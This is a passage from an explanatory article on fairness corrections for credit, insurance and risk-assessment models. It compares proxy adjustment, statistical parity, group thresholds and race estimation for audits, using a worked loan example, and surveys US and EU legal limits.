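In tests on artificial data, the adjustment reduced that highest share by 35% to 72%. For proxies that were also strong predictors, it kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also used census data from California, where having little education partly reveals that a person belongs to the category "some other race". The table shows how well a model predicted income with different versions of the education feature.

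| Education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| adjusted by a neural network | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The feature counted as a proxy only because Sharma lowered the Bayes factor limit from 19 to 3 for this test, and deleting it reduced accuracy very little.

A more serious problem is that the income model receives the other features as well as the adjusted one. The adjustment depends only on those other features, so a flexible model can learn to subtract it and recover the original value, and the inputs together contain as much information about group as they did before. Sharma's experiments also didn't measure whether the adjustment narrows gaps in decisions, which is what an applicant would care about.

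### Equal outcomes through irrelevant features

A developer can also train a model to give both groups the same distribution of scores, which is called statistical parity. Averaging doesn't guarantee this. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the accurate price equals a single feature, *X*₁. Another feature, *X*₂, affects only how variable a customer's claims are. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with *X*₁ and 0.9 with *X*₂, but it adds no information about claims once both features are known.

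Charging *X*₁ doesn't use the attribute directly or through a proxy, but it fails statistical parity because *X*₁ is correlated with the attribute. It also fails two other common criteria: equalized odds, which requires that prices don't depend on the attribute among people with the same claims, and predictive parity, which requires that claims don't depend on the attribute among people who pay the same price.

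An insurer bound by statistical parity could set much more accurate prices than a single premium for everyone, which Lindholm and colleagues conclude is its only option. In the example, the price 0.99*X*₁ − 0.11*X*₂ is uncorrelated with the attribute, and also independent of it because the variables are jointly normal. This price has a correlation of 0.99 with the accurate price. But it gives a discount to customers with a high *X*₂, which is unrelated to their expected claims.

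In 2018, Zachary Lipton and colleagues made this objection to methods that use the attribute only in training. In their example, an employer wants to hire men and women at equal rates, but women have less work experience on average. A model that can't use gender in its decisions learns to reward long hair. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women, whom the policy was meant to help. The model produces no discriminatory pairs, but its decisions still depend on how closely people resemble a typical member of a group.

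This objection applies less to averaging, because an averaged model gives hair length no weight if it doesn't affect the outcome among people of the same gender.

Recent theory explains why the problem arises. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study the most accurate predictions that satisfy statistical parity. With the attribute available, the best method moves both groups' scores to a common distribution between them. Without it, earlier work by Divol and Gaucher had shown that the best method relies on how strongly a person's features point to one group:

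Δ(*x*) = P(Green | *x*) / P(Green) − P(Purple | *x*) / P(Purple)

In the loan file, Δ is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 in North and −1.2 in South. The method would raise low-income scores in South and lower them in North until both reached 0.5. A low-income Green in South would gain as much as a low-income Purple there, because South is where most Purples live.

Guessing each person's group and then applying the aware correction generally doesn't achieve parity. Full parity can also greatly reduce accuracy, so Generali Lince and colleagues let developers choose how large a gap to allow. One version of their method makes gradual changes across the population, while another equalises the predictions for some people and leaves the others alone. On law-school and crime data, their algorithm matched or outperformed existing ones. Choosing between the two versions seems to be mainly an ethical decision,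 because it determines who bears the burden of closing the gap.

### Using the attribute in the decision

Some corrections use a person's group in the decision. Hardt and colleagues, whose equal opportunity criterion appeared earlier, keep the scores unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group.

Suppose the labels in the loan file record repayment. The blind model approves every Purple who would repay but only 90% of the Greens who would, because it rejects the 50 low-income Greens in South. The lender can meet the criterion by lowering the threshold for Greens to 0.2. All the Greens then get loans, and the gap in approval rates widens from 30 points to 40. The lower threshold also creates discriminatory pairs, since a low-income applicant in South now gets a loan only if Green.

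To equalize approval rates, the lender would have to use different thresholds for the two groups and, in this file, choose some applicants by lottery. If each group received 375 of the 750 loans, the lender could approve all 50 low-income Purples in North but only 125 of the 200 low-income Greens there.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that even a decision-maker who cares about equity should use race to make the most accurate predictions possible, and then set thresholds to pursue equity. With survey data on US students, they found that for any share of Black students admitted, race-aware predictions selected students with better college grades. The audit by Coots and colleagues also found that adding race and gender made risk estimates accurate for each group. The argument holds only if the labels measure what the decision-maker wants to know. A race-aware model trained on the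 loan officers' decisions, for example, would reproduce their prejudice.

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch also rejects unawareness. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for every group. For example, among people a model classifies as likely defaulters, the share who would actually repay should be about the same in each group. In the repayment version of the loan example, the blind model fails this test because all 50 Greens it refuses would have repaid, while none of the 200 Purples it refuses would have. The aware model passes, even though it has discriminatory pairs.

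This criterion usually conflicts with equalized odds. Suppose 45 out of 100 people in one group would default, and 24 out of 100 in another. A model flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags would default and 90% of the people it doesn't flag would repay, so its predictions are equally reliable. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 55 people who would repay in the first group (18%) and only 4 of the 76 in the second (5%).

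Many researchers regard both criteria as reasonable and conclude that complete fairness is impossible. Hinsch replies that a lender doesn't know who will repay, so the risk of error should be calculated from the model's prediction, which the lender does know. In his example, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can calculate his risk of a false alarm from the error rate among innocent people, but security staff can't do the same because they don't know he is innocent.

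This is a good reason for a lender to want equally reliable predictions. It is less convincing as a complete account of procedural fairness, because reliable borrowers in the first group still face more than three times the risk of a wrongful refusal. Hinsch treats that disparity as a question of distributive justice, which he says also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the outcomes fit a just distribution across society. He assumes that the data are reliable, so the criterion can't detect label bias.

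The table lists which corrections bring back discriminatory pairs.

| Correction | Uses the applicant's group when deciding | Discriminatory pairs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaging over groups | no | none | less accurate; other gaps remain |
| deleting proxies | no | none | loses useful information |
| adjusting proxies | no | none | combinations of features still reveal group |
| training for parity without the attribute | no | none | can reward irrelevant features |
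| separate thresholds | yes | usually | treats identical applicants differently |
| race-aware prediction | yes | whenever group changes a decision | reproduces biased labels |

### Estimating race for an audit

Every correction in the table requires data on the protected attribute at some stage, and so does measuring the gap. Lenders and regulators who lack the data often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

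P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are Purple, and the applicant lives in South, where 80% of Purples and 20% of Greens live. The estimated probability of being Purple is 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%. A newer version adds the first name. Both versions assume that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which often isn't true because relatives live near each other.

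US regulators used such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough for cases with large sums at stake.

The loan example shows how the errors can go in either direction. Suppose an auditor estimates group from district alone, so that everyone in North has an 80% chance of being Green and everyone in South a 20% chance. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, discuss three ways to use such probabilities. Applied to the loan file, they give these gaps in approval rates:

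| Method | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| true gap | 30 points | 50 points |
| put each person in the likelier group | 50 points | 30 points |
| count each person partly in each group | 30 points | 18 points |
| regress approvals on the probabilities | 83 points | 50 points |

Counting people partly in each group works for the blind model because its decisions don't depend on group once district is known. Regression works for the aware model, whose decisions don't depend on district once group is known, but for the blind model it estimates that 117% of Greens get loans. An auditor therefore has to know how a model uses location before choosing a method, which may be what the audit was meant to find out.

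Where location directly affects decisions, Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone, which avoids this error but makes the results less precise. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, they combined surnames with racial shares for each income level. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, down from 10.6 with fractional counting and standard shares. The researchers work at Stratyfy, which sells lending software. They also cite a study of small-business loans in which the racial gap was 1.4 points when measured by fractional counting with BISG, and 2.3 when race was estimated from photographs.

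Errors in guessed race also affect audits that adjust for other features. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that when a regression treats guessed race as real, each group's coefficient becomes a mixture of several groups' true effects. This tends to shrink the estimated gaps, even if most guesses are right.

One study compared guessed with self-reported race for voters in North Carolina, using car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Errors in the guesses varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, and were correlated with premiums even after adjusting for other factors. As a result, the guesses could make racial gaps look smaller or larger than they were. An audit can therefore be unreliable even if it guesses individuals' race with high accuracy.

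### Legal limits

US law generally keeps lenders from asking about race. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report it. A mortgage lender can measure its racial gap directly, while a credit card company usually has to estimate it. Xin and colleagues describe a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York under which insurers might infer race to measure racial gaps.

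Race-aware prediction and separate thresholds by race would be disparate treatment, so American lenders can't use either. Sharma notes that it has not been definitively settled whether methods that use race only in training are legal.

Employers can't rely on group averages even when the averages are accurate. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average.

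The main obstacle to these corrections in criminal courts is the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. Yang and Dobbie describe a broad legal consensus against using race as an input to risk assessments. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court said that a state could not argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race. Some scholars disagree with the consensus. J.C. Oleson compared using race in risk assessment to using it as one factor among many in university admissions, which the Court allowed in 2003. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions makes that comparison much weaker.

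European law bars insurers from using gender to set premiums. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. High-risk systems include most credit scoring and hiring tools. Providers must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

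Sex and age are not among these specially restricted categories, so a European lender can process them under the ordinary data protection rules. The permission could cover using ethnicity to train an averaged model, which needs the data only during development. But the permission doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination, so it probably wouldn't let the lender set a different threshold for each ethnic group.
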